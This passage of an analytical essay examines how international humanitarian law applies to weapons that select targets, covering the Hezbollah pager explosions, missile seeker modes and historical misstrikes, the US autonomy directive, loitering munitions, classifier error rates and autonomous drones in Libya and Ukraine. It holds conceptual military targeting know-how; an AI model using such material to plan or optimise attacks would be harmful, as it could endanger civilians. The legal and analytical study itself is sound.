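The receiver in each pager responded to a message and had no way to identify who was holding the device. Israel therefore chose its victims mainly through its choice of buyer. Israeli intelligence sold the pagers to Hezbollah through a front company, and reportedly quoted other interested buyers high prices to put them off. Hezbollah then gave the pagers to the people it thought should have them, and those people were in effect Israel's targets.

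Cohen and Shany think this was a good guide to who was a fighter. Hezbollah had some 30,000 fighters and 20,000 reservists, so 5,000 secure pagers probably went to people its commanders particularly needed to reach. That inference is reasonable, but Hezbollah said the pagers belonged to "employees of various Hezbollah units and institutions" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2024). Hezbollah runs hospitals and welfare services as well as an army. Some pagers went to medical staff, and one injured the Iranian ambassador.

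Even a perfect list of recipients would not have shown who had each pager that afternoon. One girl died while taking the beeping pager to her father. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Security Council in *Disrespect for international law is a matter of international peace and security* that authorities had reportedly dismantled unexploded devices in universities, banks and hospitals.

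Critics say this ignorance made the attack indiscriminate. Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker cannot direct an explosive at a specific military target without reliably knowing where the explosive is. UN human rights experts said in a statement from the UN human rights office, OHCHR (2024), that there was "no way of knowing who possessed each device and who was nearby", and concluded that the attackers had failed to verify each target. Amnesty International wants an investigation into possible war crimes.

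Cohen and Shany reply that the pagers were military objectives, because fighters used them to communicate, and that most of the holders were lawful targets too. William Boothby, a retired British air force lawyer, accepts part of this in *Exploding Pagers and the Law* (Articles of War, 2024). He thinks planners could probably assume that pagers issued for military purposes would be in the possession of military users. But he adds that Hezbollah members with purely political, diplomatic or administrative roles are civilians, and that targeting them would be unlawful.

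Treating the pager as the target makes an injured nurse incidental harm instead of a mistaken target, but the attacker must still estimate how many such injuries to expect. Cohen and Shany more or less accept this, since they think the complaints about indiscriminate attack are really about proportionality.

They also suppose that Israel expected 5 to 10% of the people holding the pagers to be civilians, without knowing which ones. With 3,000 explosions, 150 to 300 civilians would be holding a pager when it went off. They compare this to a missile barrage in which 5 to 10% of the missiles miss, and argue that no one would call such a barrage unlawful merely because some misses were almost certain.

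The comparison is only partly convincing. A missile that misses has not gone where its user aimed it, whereas a pager that explodes in a nurse's hand has worked as intended. The error is in identifying the person, and the law presumes that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt. But it does not require an attacker to be certain. Cohen and Shany favour the US manual's test of a commander's "genuine and good faith professional opinion", and under that test much depends on Israel's unpublished intelligence about how the pagers were distributed.

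### Adding up thousands of small explosions

Judging proportionality requires deciding whether this was one attack or thousands. Cohen and Shany treat it as one because the pagers exploded at almost the same time, so they weigh the total harm against the total advantage. That advantage was large, because Hezbollah lost its communications and many of its operatives just before a wider Israeli campaign, and its leaders had to meet in person, which exposed them to air strikes. Bombing the same people in crowded parts of Beirut would probably have killed far more civilians.

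Craig Martin, an American law professor quoted in the International Bar Association's *Lebanon device attacks*, doubts that anyone could have made a detailed assessment of the explosions, individually or together, without knowing where the explosives were. The objection is stronger for the individual explosions. A planner could estimate average harm from the size of the charge and the habits of the users, but an average doesn't show which user is driving a bus or carrying a baby. Article 36 had this kind of pooled assessment in mind when it insisted on control over *individual* attacks.

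The best answer to Martin is that the charges were small. Just Security's *Israel's Pager Operation*, a March 2025 defence of the attack, describes a video in which a pager explodes in a shop with fourteen other people nearby, and only its holder is hurt. Israel had tested the devices with the aim of injuring the holder but not the person beside them. If the explosions were reliably that limited, the attacker needed to know less about the surroundings. But one video cannot show whether 3,000 explosions followed the same pattern. Cohen and Shany knew of no reports of injured bystanders, but days later Lucas Roorda's *Is it Cake?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) listed among the victims several people who had been standing close to pager users.

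The same defence gives a civilian death rate of 0.4%, based on 12 civilian deaths in 3,000 explosions. By its own count there were about 30 deaths in total, so civilians made up about 40% of the dead. The 0.4% figure is low mainly because the pagers seldom killed anyone. It also leaves out the injured. Lebanon's health ministry reported that 300 people lost both eyes and 500 lost one. In any case, planners are legally responsible for the harm they could expect beforehand, so the actual death toll cannot by itself show whether the attack was lawful.

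### The ban on disguised explosives

Article 7(2) of Amended Protocol II prohibits booby-traps and other devices "in the form of apparently harmless portable objects" if they are "specifically designed and constructed to contain explosive material". The UN's treaty register lists Israel as one of the protocol's 107 parties. Where this ban applies, it applies even if every victim is a fighter.

Lawyers first had to work out what kind of weapon the pagers were. Boothby provisionally called them booby-traps because reports suggested that an innocent act by the holder completed the trigger. Pagers that exploded untouched in people's pockets fit that description less well. Finucane answers that a booby-trap only has to go off *when* someone does something apparently safe, such as carrying a pager, and that the act need not cause the explosion. He notes that the definition of a mine, by contrast,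 expressly requires a person or vehicle to set it off. Cohen and Shany are less sure that the pagers were booby-traps. They also doubt that they were "other devices", because Israel shipped them rather than placing them by hand. Laurie Blank, a law professor at Emory University quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Did Middle East device attack violate international law?*, also questioned the booby-trap label and thought the attack "most likely lawful".

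The words "designed and constructed" are also disputed. The general definition of a booby-trap includes objects that someone has "adapted", but Article 7(2) leaves that word out. Aurel Sari (2024), in *On Law, Cake and Booby-Traps*, infers that the ban covers only purpose-built objects. Several military manuals support him, as does the negotiating record, which refers to "prefabricated" booby-traps that could be mass-produced. Roorda finds it implausible that states would include adapted objects in the definition and then exempt them from the ban. Sari's reading fits the text better, but it doesn't necessarily help Israel, because he accepts that a device can be purpose-built even if it contains ready-made parts. In the CBS News report *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*, two retired Mossad agents described how they had built the devices.

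Cohen and Shany also suggest that the ban does not apply because military equipment is not a "harmless" object. They found an early draft that expressly exempted military equipment and supplies. The final text has no such exemption, so states may equally have considered the idea and dropped it. On the facts reported so far, Article 7(2) looks like a more serious problem for Israel than distinction or proportionality, because unpublished intelligence is less likely to change the answer.

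### A command without a view of the target

Unlike a mine, the pagers exploded on a human command. Senior Israeli officials approved the attack, and someone sent the signal at a chosen time. Until then, Israel could have stopped the attack by not sending it. Someone who detonates a roadside bomb by radio can also hold back, but makes that decision while watching the target. Israel's timing apparently had little to do with who was holding the pagers. Finucane recounts that American officials told the news site Axios that Israel acted because it feared Hezbollah had discovered the tampering and the chance would soon be lost.

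Israel's knowledge of the holders came from the sale and from whatever its intelligence services learned afterwards. Sending the signal added nothing to that knowledge, since a human command at the moment of detonation does not by itself give the user knowledge of the target. In this respect the sender was closer to a commander who mines a track that enemy soldiers normally use than to a firer watching the road.

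## The guided missile: steering to a target and finding one

Unlike a mine or a planted bomb, which stays where someone put it, a missile may fly for many kilometres before it strikes. The people who fire it usually have a particular target in mind, but it may hit something else because the target can move, hide or drop out of view during the flight.

The word "guidance" covers both steering a missile to a target that a person has already picked and finding an object that fits a target profile when nobody has pointed to that object. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) concluded that the vast majority of guided munitions use autonomy only to reach and hit targets that people have assigned to them. They also warn that missile engineers may call a weapon "autonomous" because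 it reaches its assigned target unaided, which does not mean that it selects the target.

### Correcting the course

A guided missile steers through a feedback loop. Instruments measure the error, which is the angle between the missile's heading and the direction it should take. Fins turn the missile to reduce the error, and the instruments measure again, many times a second. If the heading is 8 degrees off and each correction halves the error, it shrinks to 4 degrees, then 2, then 1. In general, a correction that removes a fraction k of an error E leaves an error of (1 − k)E. If the target swerves, the error grows and later corrections shrink it again.

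The loop needs a reference to steer towards, such as a map position, a spot of light or a radar echo. It does not test whether the reference is the right one, so even a loop that works perfectly will steer the missile to the wrong place if the reference is wrong.

### From map coordinates to a seeker that searches

The simplest reference is a point on the map. A person enters the coordinates, and the missile compares them with its own position, which it gets from satellite signals or from instruments that record its movements. The missile has no target profile, because it measures nothing about the object at that point. If a rocket launcher drives away during the flight, the missile hits the ground where the launcher stood. In May 1999, American bombs struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The bombs hit the coordinates they had been given, which, by the American account,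 planners had mistaken for those of a Yugoslav arms agency.

With laser guidance, an operator holds a laser beam on the target and the bomb's seeker steers towards the reflected light. American forces first used such bombs in the Vietnam War. The operator chooses the point of impact and can adjust it until the last seconds. If a bus appears, for example, they may be able to divert the bomb into an empty field by moving the laser spot there. The seeker only has to find the spot, which cloud or smoke can hide. The operator can also misidentify the target.

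With lock-on before launch, the operator doesn't have to keep a beam on the target. A soldier or pilot points the seeker at one object, checks that it has locked on to that object's heat or radar echo, and fires. The person has chosen the individual target, and the seeker must track it as the view changes. The seeker may lose the target, for example when a burning flare gives off more heat than the aircraft that dropped it. The missile then follows something nobody selected, even though the operator chose the original target as definitely as someone aiming a rifle.

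The target is often too far away or below the horizon for a seeker to detect it from the launch point. For lock-on after launch, the crew sends the missile towards the target's expected position, and the seeker switches on near the end of the flight. People have set that position, a time and some kind of target profile in advance. The seeker then has to identify the target among the objects in view, and if there are several, a rule in its software determines which one it selects. The crew launches on the basis of the last sighting. Nobody can redirect a true "fire and forget" missile, so the crew cannot act on anything they learn after launching one.

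Even during a short flight, a target ship can move far enough that the missile's seeker may have to search an area containing other ships. A ship travelling at 20 knots covers about 6 kilometres in ten minutes, so by then it may be anywhere in an area of some 120 square kilometres. After twenty minutes the area is about 480 square kilometres. Suppose that other ships of similar size are spread at random, with an average of one per 1,000 square kilometres. If the seeker has to cover the whole area, the chance that at least one of those ships is inside it is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%, after ten minutes and about 38% after twenty.

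Users can narrow the search in other ways. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report on a meeting of experts, the MU90 torpedo uses its own sensors after launch to detect and attack a submarine, but its programming stops it from operating above a certain depth. That limit protects surface ships without the torpedo having to recognise them. The heavier Sea Hake torpedo also finds its target by sonar after launch, but an operator can redirect it through a trailing cable.

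### Radar homing

Radar-homing missiles differ in where the radio waves come from. An active seeker sends out its own waves and steers the missile towards the echo, so the launching aircraft can leave. But as Boulanin and Verbruggen explain, active seekers tend to be heavier than passive ones, have a shorter range, and are easier for an enemy to detect. Many missiles therefore switch theirs on only for the last part of the flight.

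In semi-active homing, a radar on the ground or on the launching ship or aircraft illuminates the target, and the missile carries only a receiver for the reflections. The crew chooses where to point the beam and has to keep it on the target. If they switch it off, the missile has no signal to follow, so they can in principle call off the attack. The missile follows whatever reflects the beam strongly enough and in the expected way.

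Anti-radiation missiles also carry only a receiver, but they steer towards the enemy's own radar transmissions. An active radar is fairly good evidence of a military target, but airports and merchant ships use radar too, so the strength of that evidence depends largely on how narrowly the target profile describes the signal.

A few radar- or heat-seeking missiles can search an area for a type of target. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the British Dual-Mode Brimstone, which can fly to an area its operator has defined and look there for armoured vehicles. Its radar reportedly produces images detailed enough for the missile to reject buses, cars and buildings. The operator has to judge beforehand whether civilians or friendly troops are likely to be in the area. Norway's Naval Strike Missile compares the heat image of a ship with models its operators have built from photographs. Its manufacturer,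 Kongsberg, puts the probability of an accidental attack on a civilian ship at close to zero, but a manufacturer's claim about its own product is weak evidence, especially for crowded waters and ships that nobody has photographed.

### Sensor-fuzed munitions

A sensor-fuzed munition steers even less than a homing missile and relies on finding a target. A gun crew fires a shell that opens above a patch of ground and releases one or more small warheads. Each warhead spins as it descends, so that its heat and radar sensors sweep the ground. If the readings fit the profile of an armoured vehicle, the warhead fires a slug of metal down through the vehicle's roof. If they never fit, the warhead is designed to destroy itself.

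The crew chooses where and when the warhead searches, and the sensors determine which vehicle it hits, if any. This last step is mechanically similar to the triggering of an anti-tank mine, but the warhead searches for seconds over a few hundred metres, while a mine may wait for years. An observer who has just watched six tanks drive into a clearing knows nearly everything the sensors could respond to, whereas a crew firing the same shell at a wood where tanks might be hiding knows much less.

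The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter many small explosive charges, but makes an exception based partly on this kind of selectivity. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten charges if each charge weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target object, and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. The Ottawa Convention, by contrast, bans anti-personnel mines however well their sensors work. One reason for the difference is probably how long each weapon stays dangerous. The cluster munitions exemption does not require the sensors to tell a military lorry from a civilian one, so the crew still has to find out who is in the area.

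### The Exocets and the Atlantic Conveyor

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine navy jets each launched an Exocet, a French-built anti-ship missile, at a group of British ships. The pilots hoped to sink an aircraft carrier, but the missiles hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship that the British government had requisitioned. Twelve people died, including the ship's captain, Ian North.

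According to *The Exocet Threat*, a page on a research website about the sinking, the pilot was supposed to identify the target using the aircraft's radar, which was better than the missile's, and pass the coordinates to the missile. The missile would then fly low over the waves towards them and switch on its own radar near the end. Until then, decoys could not distract it. This is lock-on after launch, with a deliberately short search.

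The pilots climbed above the horizon twice for a brief look, and on the second climb their radar showed one small echo and two large ones behind it. They gave the missiles the position of the largest, fired and turned for home. The British had only a brief warning, according to their government's account of the campaign in its official journal, The Gazette. Warships fired chaff, clouds of metallic strips that reflect radar and can look like a ship to a missile's seeker, but the Atlantic Conveyor had none.

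What happened next is less certain. About a week after the attack, the Ministry of Defence prepared a paper for the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, titled *Exocet Attack, 25th May*. It concluded that the frigate HMS Ambuscade had lured the missiles away from herself with chaff, and that they had then homed in on the unprotected container ship. Most later histories give much the same account.

*Atlantic Conveyor*, the main page of the research website, gives a different reconstruction by Gordon Brooks, who plotted the bearings of the ships and missiles and interviewed senior British officers. Brooks thinks the pilots had correctly picked the carrier HMS Hermes. Both Hermes and Ambuscade fired chaff, and the missiles may at first have followed it. After they passed behind Ambuscade, their radars had to find a new target. Hermes had turned her bow towards the missiles to present a smaller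 echo, so the Atlantic Conveyor, which was almost side-on, now gave the larger echo of the two ships.

She was supposed to point her stern at the missiles. Brooks suggests that someone on Hermes meant to order a turn of 40 degrees to port but instead sent an order to turn to port onto course 040, which turned her much too far. There is no proof of this, though Admiral Woodward, who commanded the carrier group, told him that the course made no sense. The reconstruction would explain why witnesses on Hermes saw the missiles come straight at her and veer away at the last moment, but it relies partly on memories, some collected long afterwards.

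If Brooks is right, the seeker compared the echoes in view and chose the largest, so a ship could become the target because a different ship had turned and returned a smaller echo. A pressure mine, by contrast, responds only to whether the person stepping on it weighs enough. Anderson and colleagues distinguished weapons that something merely triggers from weapons that select among several targets. On Brooks's account, a missile from the 1970s already belonged to the second group. The pilots did not pick out a container ship in either version of events.

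The Atlantic Conveyor was almost certainly a lawful target, because she was carrying helicopters and equipment for a forward airstrip. The missile's seeker could not detect that cargo, and a neutral freighter of the same size on the same course would have produced much the same echo. Only the pilots and their commanders could find out beforehand whether a neutral ship was likely to be there.

### Siberia Airlines Flight 1812

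On 4 October 2001, Siberia Airlines Flight 1812 was crossing the Black Sea on its way from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk. Ukrainian forces were holding an air-defence exercise in Crimea and firing missiles at a target drone. The airliner broke up and fell into the sea, killing all 66 passengers and 12 crew.

The Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates air accidents in several former Soviet states, concluded that the aircraft was brought down by the warhead of an S-200, a long-range anti-aircraft missile with semi-active homing. According to the usual account, a missile of another type had already destroyed the drone, so the S-200 flew on. Its seeker picked up the airliner about 250 kilometres further away, and the missile exploded just above the plane.

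Semi-active homing makes this possible because the radar beam continues past the object its crew is aiming at. The seeker could follow the drone's reflection while the drone was in the air, then that of another aircraft in the beam once the drone was gone. Both reflections fell inside the profile P, which did not distinguish a drone from an airliner with 78 people on board. The crew could have switched off the radar, but only if they had realised in time that the missile was following something else.

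Ukraine at first denied that one of its missiles was to blame, and later compensated the victims' families without accepting legal liability. Ukrainian courts have since rejected the airline's claim for damages, and some Ukrainian experts dispute that the missile could have hit the aircraft. The investigators' conclusion remains the most widely accepted.

This was a peacetime exercise, so the rules on attack in armed conflict did not apply, though the practical lesson is the same as in war. The planners had chosen a harmless target, but they also had to keep everything else that could reflect the beam out of the missile's reach. Because the missile's range was so long, that meant closing a very large area of sky.

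### Why "fire and forget" can count as semi-autonomous

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, contains the most influential attempt to classify such missiles. Under the directive, a missile that only homes in on a target an operator has selected is semi-autonomous. The directive excludes laser-guided bombs because an operator guides them by hand.

A separate clause deals with "fire and forget" and lock-on-after-launch missiles, whose seekers detect targets within a region called the "acquisition basket". These missiles count as semi-autonomous if their users rely on tactics, techniques and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the only targets in the basket when the seeker switches on are the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Crews can raise that probability by firing soon after a sighting, keeping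 the flight short, or approaching from a direction with no other traffic.

The clause matters in practice because a weapon meant only for semi-autonomous use is exempt from the approval from senior officials that most new autonomous weapons need before formal development and again before they enter service.

There is a good case for the category. If a crew has identified an enemy frigate on an empty sea and nothing else can reach the basket in time, the seeker is only finding the ship the crew chose. The outcome is nearly the same as with lock-on before launch, and it would be strange to treat the two attacks as different in kind because the ship was beyond the horizon at launch. The clause also draws attention to steps the law already requires of attackers, such as checking the target and finding out what is near it. A rule based only on hardware would treat a shot across an empty ocean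 the same as one into a busy strait.

Such a definition would also cover many older weapons. States have used homing missiles for decades, mostly without thinking that they were letting a machine choose the target. A definition that covered all these missiles might be too broad to help regulate the newer weapons that worry people most.

The objection is that the category depends on what the user does rather than on how the missile works. Once the seeker is on, it applies the same rule whether the crew has watched the target for an hour or fired on an unconfirmed report. If the frigate the crew selected is the only ship in area B, the missile steers to it, but if a freighter is also there, the missile selects one of the two, which is autonomous targeting in the plainest sense.

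The operator of a Brimstone missile can mark one vehicle with a laser, leaving the missile only to steer. The operator can instead give it an area to search, where it strikes whatever fits its profile of an armoured vehicle. That search would count as autonomous targeting, even if every vehicle there turned out to belong to the enemy, because a type of vehicle is not a specific target group.

The phrase "maximize the probability" is also weak because it sets no minimum. In the earlier example, a crew that cannot fire until twenty minutes after the last sighting faces a 38% chance that an unselected ship is in the search area. If the crew has done everything it could to improve those odds, it satisfies the clause read literally, but the law of war might still forbid the shot. The 1982 crews also used tactics that should have confined the search to the ship they wanted, and the missiles hit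 another one.

Defenders of the directive can partly answer this, because it requires commanders to use each weapon in line with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous and forbids them to move a weapon out of an exempt use without specific approval. Orders and training, not just habit, therefore govern how the user employs the weapon. But an outsider who examined the missile could not verify those orders, and another state that bought it need not follow them. Just Security also points out that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the drone strike on a tank formation would be responsible for unlawful attacks on the tanks after they had scattered.

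Even an attack correctly classified as semi-autonomous can leave part of the choice of target to the seeker. If an operator selects a flotilla of six warships as a specific group and fires one missile at it, the seeker's rule determines which ship is hit and therefore which crew dies. Legally this is much less troubling than a choice between a warship and a freighter, because the operator has already established that all six ships are military objectives and can weigh the harm to civilians for each. The semi-autonomous category makes most sense as a description of an attack like this one, where a person knows what is in the area the seeker will search. It works less well as a permanent label for a missile, because the hardware cannot ensure that the operator has that knowledge. The tactics behind the category also depend on a short interval between the sighting and the strike, which a weapon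 built to wait over an area for hours does not have.

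## Loitering weapons and drones that search an area for targets

A loitering munition can search for hours, and its users need not have seen a target beforehand, whereas a homing missile usually searches for a few minutes at most, close to where someone has recently seen one. The best-known loitering munition is the Harpy, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead, which Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes for attacking air-defence radars. It flies to an area, patrols until its receiver picks up the right kind of radar signal, and dives on the source. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure, calls it "fully autonomous". This claim is credible, even though manufacturers tend to exaggerate, because telling one type of radar from another does not take very advanced computing.

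Radars differ in frequency, pulse length and pulse spacing. The Harpy compares the signals it receives with a library of known radar signals, so its target profile P is the set of signals that match an entry. This profile is more complicated than a mine's single threshold, but an engineer can still read the library and say what would set off the weapon.

The users decide where the Harpy patrols, when it flies and which types of radar its library contains, and the weapon then selects which radar to hit and when. Palladyne AI, an American company that advertises the Harpy, says missions can last up to nine hours. The enemy crew in effect trigger the strike by switching on their radar, as a person triggers a mine by stepping on it. If they leave the radar off, the Harpy has nothing to follow, but they cannot use the radar to track the attacker's aircraft, which may be the attacker's only aim.

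Users can also launch several Harpys at once to cover a target area, according to Military Periscope's weapons database entry *Harpy lethal UAV*. One order can therefore lead to several strikes on radars that nobody has located. A type of radar is not a "specific target group" under the American directive, so this is autonomous targeting, although the weapon needs no artificial intelligence.

Even with a good library, a longer patrol is more likely to encounter a civilian radar with a matching signal. Suppose that such a radar appears in the area once every 100 hours on average. The chance that at least one appears within t hours is 1 − exp(−t/100), which is about 0.3% for a twenty-minute search and 9% for a nine-hour one. A military radar's signal also doesn't show whether its crew has parked it beside a hospital.

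The ICRC allows some flexibility in how military advantage is assessed in the proportionality calculation. If a commander launches loitering weapons against radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system, the value of each strike can include what it contributes to the whole attack. But the expected civilian harm still depends on where each radar is, which the commander may not know.

A newer model, the Mini Harpy, adds a camera and a heat sensor to the radar receiver, so it can attack targets that transmit nothing. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises "automatic search and engagement" of stationary and moving targets. Its operators have more control in one respect, because they can call off an attack at any stage, according to a company statement quoted by the defence publisher Janes. However, this requires a working link and enough time, and the weapon can hit a much wider range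 of objects than a Harpy can.

### Trained classifiers

A library works well for radars because radars of the same type send out similar signals. Pictures of the same tank vary much more, depending on the angle, the weather and whether something like a hedge hides part of it, so no engineer could list all the pixel patterns a tank can produce.

Engineers therefore train a classifier. They collect thousands of pictures, and people label each one "tank", "lorry", "car" and so on. A program puts a picture's pixel values through a formula containing perhaps millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and produces a score between 0 and 1 for "tank". During training, another program compares the score with the label and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection.

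The target profile is every picture r whose score f(r) is at least some threshold t. A person chooses t, and other people chose the training pictures and their labels, but nobody wrote the rule that turns a picture into a score. A mine's threshold is a weight in kilograms, which anyone can understand and measure, but a score has no such meaning. Possibly nobody could explain to a lawyer why one lorry scored 0.8 and another 0.3.

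If the weights stay fixed after training, the classifier gives the same picture the same score every time, so an engineer can find out how it scores any existing picture by running it on that picture. But users need to know how it will respond to scenes that nobody has photographed yet, and they can only partly learn this from testing.

Classifiers often do worse on scenes unlike their training pictures. If most of the tanks in those pictures were standing in muddy fields, the classifier may depend partly on the mud. It could then miss a tank on a clean street and flag a combine harvester in a field. An error rate measured on summer photographs may be badly wrong in snow. Enemy soldiers will also change how their vehicles look, and may try to make the software flag something harmless.

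The ICRC expects users to understand how a weapon's sensors work, how darkness and weather affect them, and how the weapon reacts to deception. It compares this with laser-guided bombs, whose users must know that smoke can block the beam. Nobody can list every condition that would defeat a classifier, which makes it harder to use responsibly than laser guidance.

### The same software in different places

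Suppose a classifier detects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. The proportion of its matches that are wrong also depends on how many vehicles of each kind are in the area, so it may not be 5%.

With 10 military and 90 civilian vehicles, the classifier on average correctly flags 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 military vehicles and wrongly flags 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 civilian ones, so 32% of the 14 matches are wrong. With 10 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles, 50 of the 59.5 matches are wrong, or 84%.

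| Civilian vehicles (with 10 military ones) | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 90 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 32% |
| 190 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |

In general, with M military and C civilian vehicles, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the share of matches that are wrong is fC / (dM + fC). Better software lowers this share, but more civilian traffic can cancel out the improvement. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.5%, without losing any detections, 34% of the matches on a road with 1,000 civilian vehicles would still be wrong, slightly more than with the original software and 90 civilian vehicles.

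Searching for longer has a similar effect. If 10 military vehicles stay parked beside a road while 90 civilian vehicles drive past each hour, the share of identifications that are wrong rises from 32% after one hour to about 83% after ten.

The calculation treats each vehicle as a separate chance of error, which is probably too simple. A classifier that mistakes one common model of van for a troop carrier may flag every such van in a delivery depot. A drone that films the same car for several minutes also gets many chances to misclassify it.

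A commander could therefore use this software lawfully over a stretch of desert that contains only enemy vehicles, but break the law by using it over a ring road. To tell these cases apart, the commander needs both the software's error rates and an estimate of the civilian traffic. Tight limits on place and time make that estimate much easier, since someone can watch one road for an hour before the launch, but not a whole province for a week.

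### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2020, forces of the Libyan government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, drove back the rival commander Khalifa Haftar's troops. Their weapons included the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM that explodes close to its target. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigates breaches of the arms embargo, wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating soldiers. The panel added that these systems were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

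Commentators soon asked whether a robot had killed someone without human supervision for the first time, but the panel's account does not establish that one had. The word "or" leaves it unclear which weapons hit the convoys, and "programmed" describes what the Kargu-2 could do, not what it did in a particular strike. The passage gives no date, place or victim for an autonomous attack. Zak Kallenborn, a drone researcher quoted in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), thought people knew only that the weapon *could* attack people autonomously, and that anything more would be difficult to verify.

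STM's chief executive denied the story and said that an operator has to press a button, the EurAsian Times reported. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish defence official İsmail Demir insisted that the procedure for giving the final order is clear, though he granted that autonomous attack was technically possible. Both men had an obvious interest in denying the story, but STM also had a clear interest in advertising the drone's autonomy to buyers before the controversy. Wreckage would not settle the question either, because the remains of a Kargu-2 look much the same whether or not someone pressed a button.

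The evidence that such weapons were in Libya is better. The panel recorded the Kargu-2 as a Turkish breach of the embargo and listed a Harpy among the weapons that reached the Tripoli government's side in breach of it.

In *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (Lieber Institute, 2021), Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, considers whether such an attack would have been lawful. He points out that the Kargu-2, unlike the Harpy, can use a classifier to select people. He accepts that it might confuse a fighter with a farmer who carries a rifle to defend his land. But he thinks commanders can almost entirely avoid the problem of distinguishing fighters from civilians by using the drone only where they expect no civilians and have taken all feasible precautions to keep them out.

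This follows from the base-rate calculation, since there are no civilians to flag if C is zero. It does not protect soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and Nasu notes that this may have mattered in Libya, where the drones were pursuing retreating troops. Software that detects weapons might spare a man who throws away his rifle, but it might not spare one who is too badly hurt to let go of it.

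### Drones in Ukraine and Russia

News reports on the war in Ukraine often use "AI drone" for several things. In the most common kind, a pilot flies the drone by video and picks a target. Software then tracks that target for the last part of the flight, when jamming is likely to cut the link. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a detailed summary of a New York Times investigation, says that until now this was the only way either side had used machine vision on a large scale. Such a drone resembles a missile that locks on before launch, except that it locks on in mid-flight.

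Software can also find the target before the pilot does. Radio Svoboda quoted an enthusiastic Ukrainian account of a system that detects a target a kilometre away and marks it with a square, even if the pilot cannot see it. If the pilot has to approve the attack, a person still chooses, but a pilot who sees only a square around a few blurred pixels is mostly relying on the classifier.

Broad claims about AI drones therefore reveal little about who selects the targets. CIA head John Ratcliffe said that Ukraine's AI-guided drones had cut the average survival time of Russian recruits on the battlefield to between 20 and 30 minutes, according to *CIA Director* (Dubovyk, 2026). "AI-guided" could describe a drone that homes in on a soldier a pilot has picked, or one that finds the soldier by itself. In September 2026 the Ukrainian news agency УНН reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026)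 that the technology could not yet fully replace the operator.

The best-documented claim that a drone selected its target without human help comes from the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026, a Molniya, a small winged Russian drone, killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes these as the first civilian deaths Ukraine has documented from a drone of this kind.

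Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of that drone and of others that had hit the city. Meduza reports that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting radio signals. Each had a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell these computers in Russia, but buyers can get them through resale markets, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. The computer in the fatal drone was unencrypted, so the investigators could see stored pictures of the terrain, and code that they said showed which kinds of target the software could recognise. They believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where the software picked out something to hit, such as a propane tank.

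Some of these findings are stronger evidence of autonomous targeting than others. The missing antenna suggests that nobody was steering, but a drone that flies to a point on the map does not need an antenna for steering either. The terrain pictures are for navigation. Only the recognition code bears directly on target selection, and the public account of it comes from officials of a country at war with Russia. New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

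Even if the Ukrainian account is right, "fully autonomous" may overstate what happened. If the operator had chosen that petrol station as the target, the software was choosing which part of it to hit, which is similar to homing. If the software could have struck any tank it recognised near the end of its route, it was selecting the target. The operator's instructions would show which was the case, but they are not public.

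The drone hit a wall before it reached its target, and flying fragments killed the three people, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). The cause was not a classifier mistaking them for something else. A human pilot might have hit the same wall, but a pilot watching the video could perhaps have seen people and turned the drone away, which nobody could do with this one.

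The legal problem in this case probably begins with the target. A propane tank is normally a civilian object. Whoever sent the drone had to establish beforehand whether the station was supplying an army, because recognising the tank, however accurately, would not show this.

In Russian-occupied Crimea, Ukraine is testing drones that select targets independently, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from them as of August 2026.

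### The dispute over generalised target profiles

A person who activates one of these weapons approves a description of targets rather than a specific target. The ICRC therefore wants users to describe only targets whose legal status is unlikely to change between activation and strike. Tanks, warships and military radars qualify because they are military by nature. Pickup trucks do not, and neither do people, whose status can change within seconds. This is the main legal reason the ICRC wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people.

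Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Texas National Security Review), argues that critics of autonomous weapons have misread the law. The principle of distinction binds people when they attack. It does not require a weapon to tell soldiers from civilians, which no rifle or bomb can do. If an anti-tank weapon might also hit farm machinery, its users must consider that when deciding where to use it. Some uses will be illegal, but others may be lawful despite a known risk of mistakes, for instance if the target is important enough and no available weapon would do less harm.

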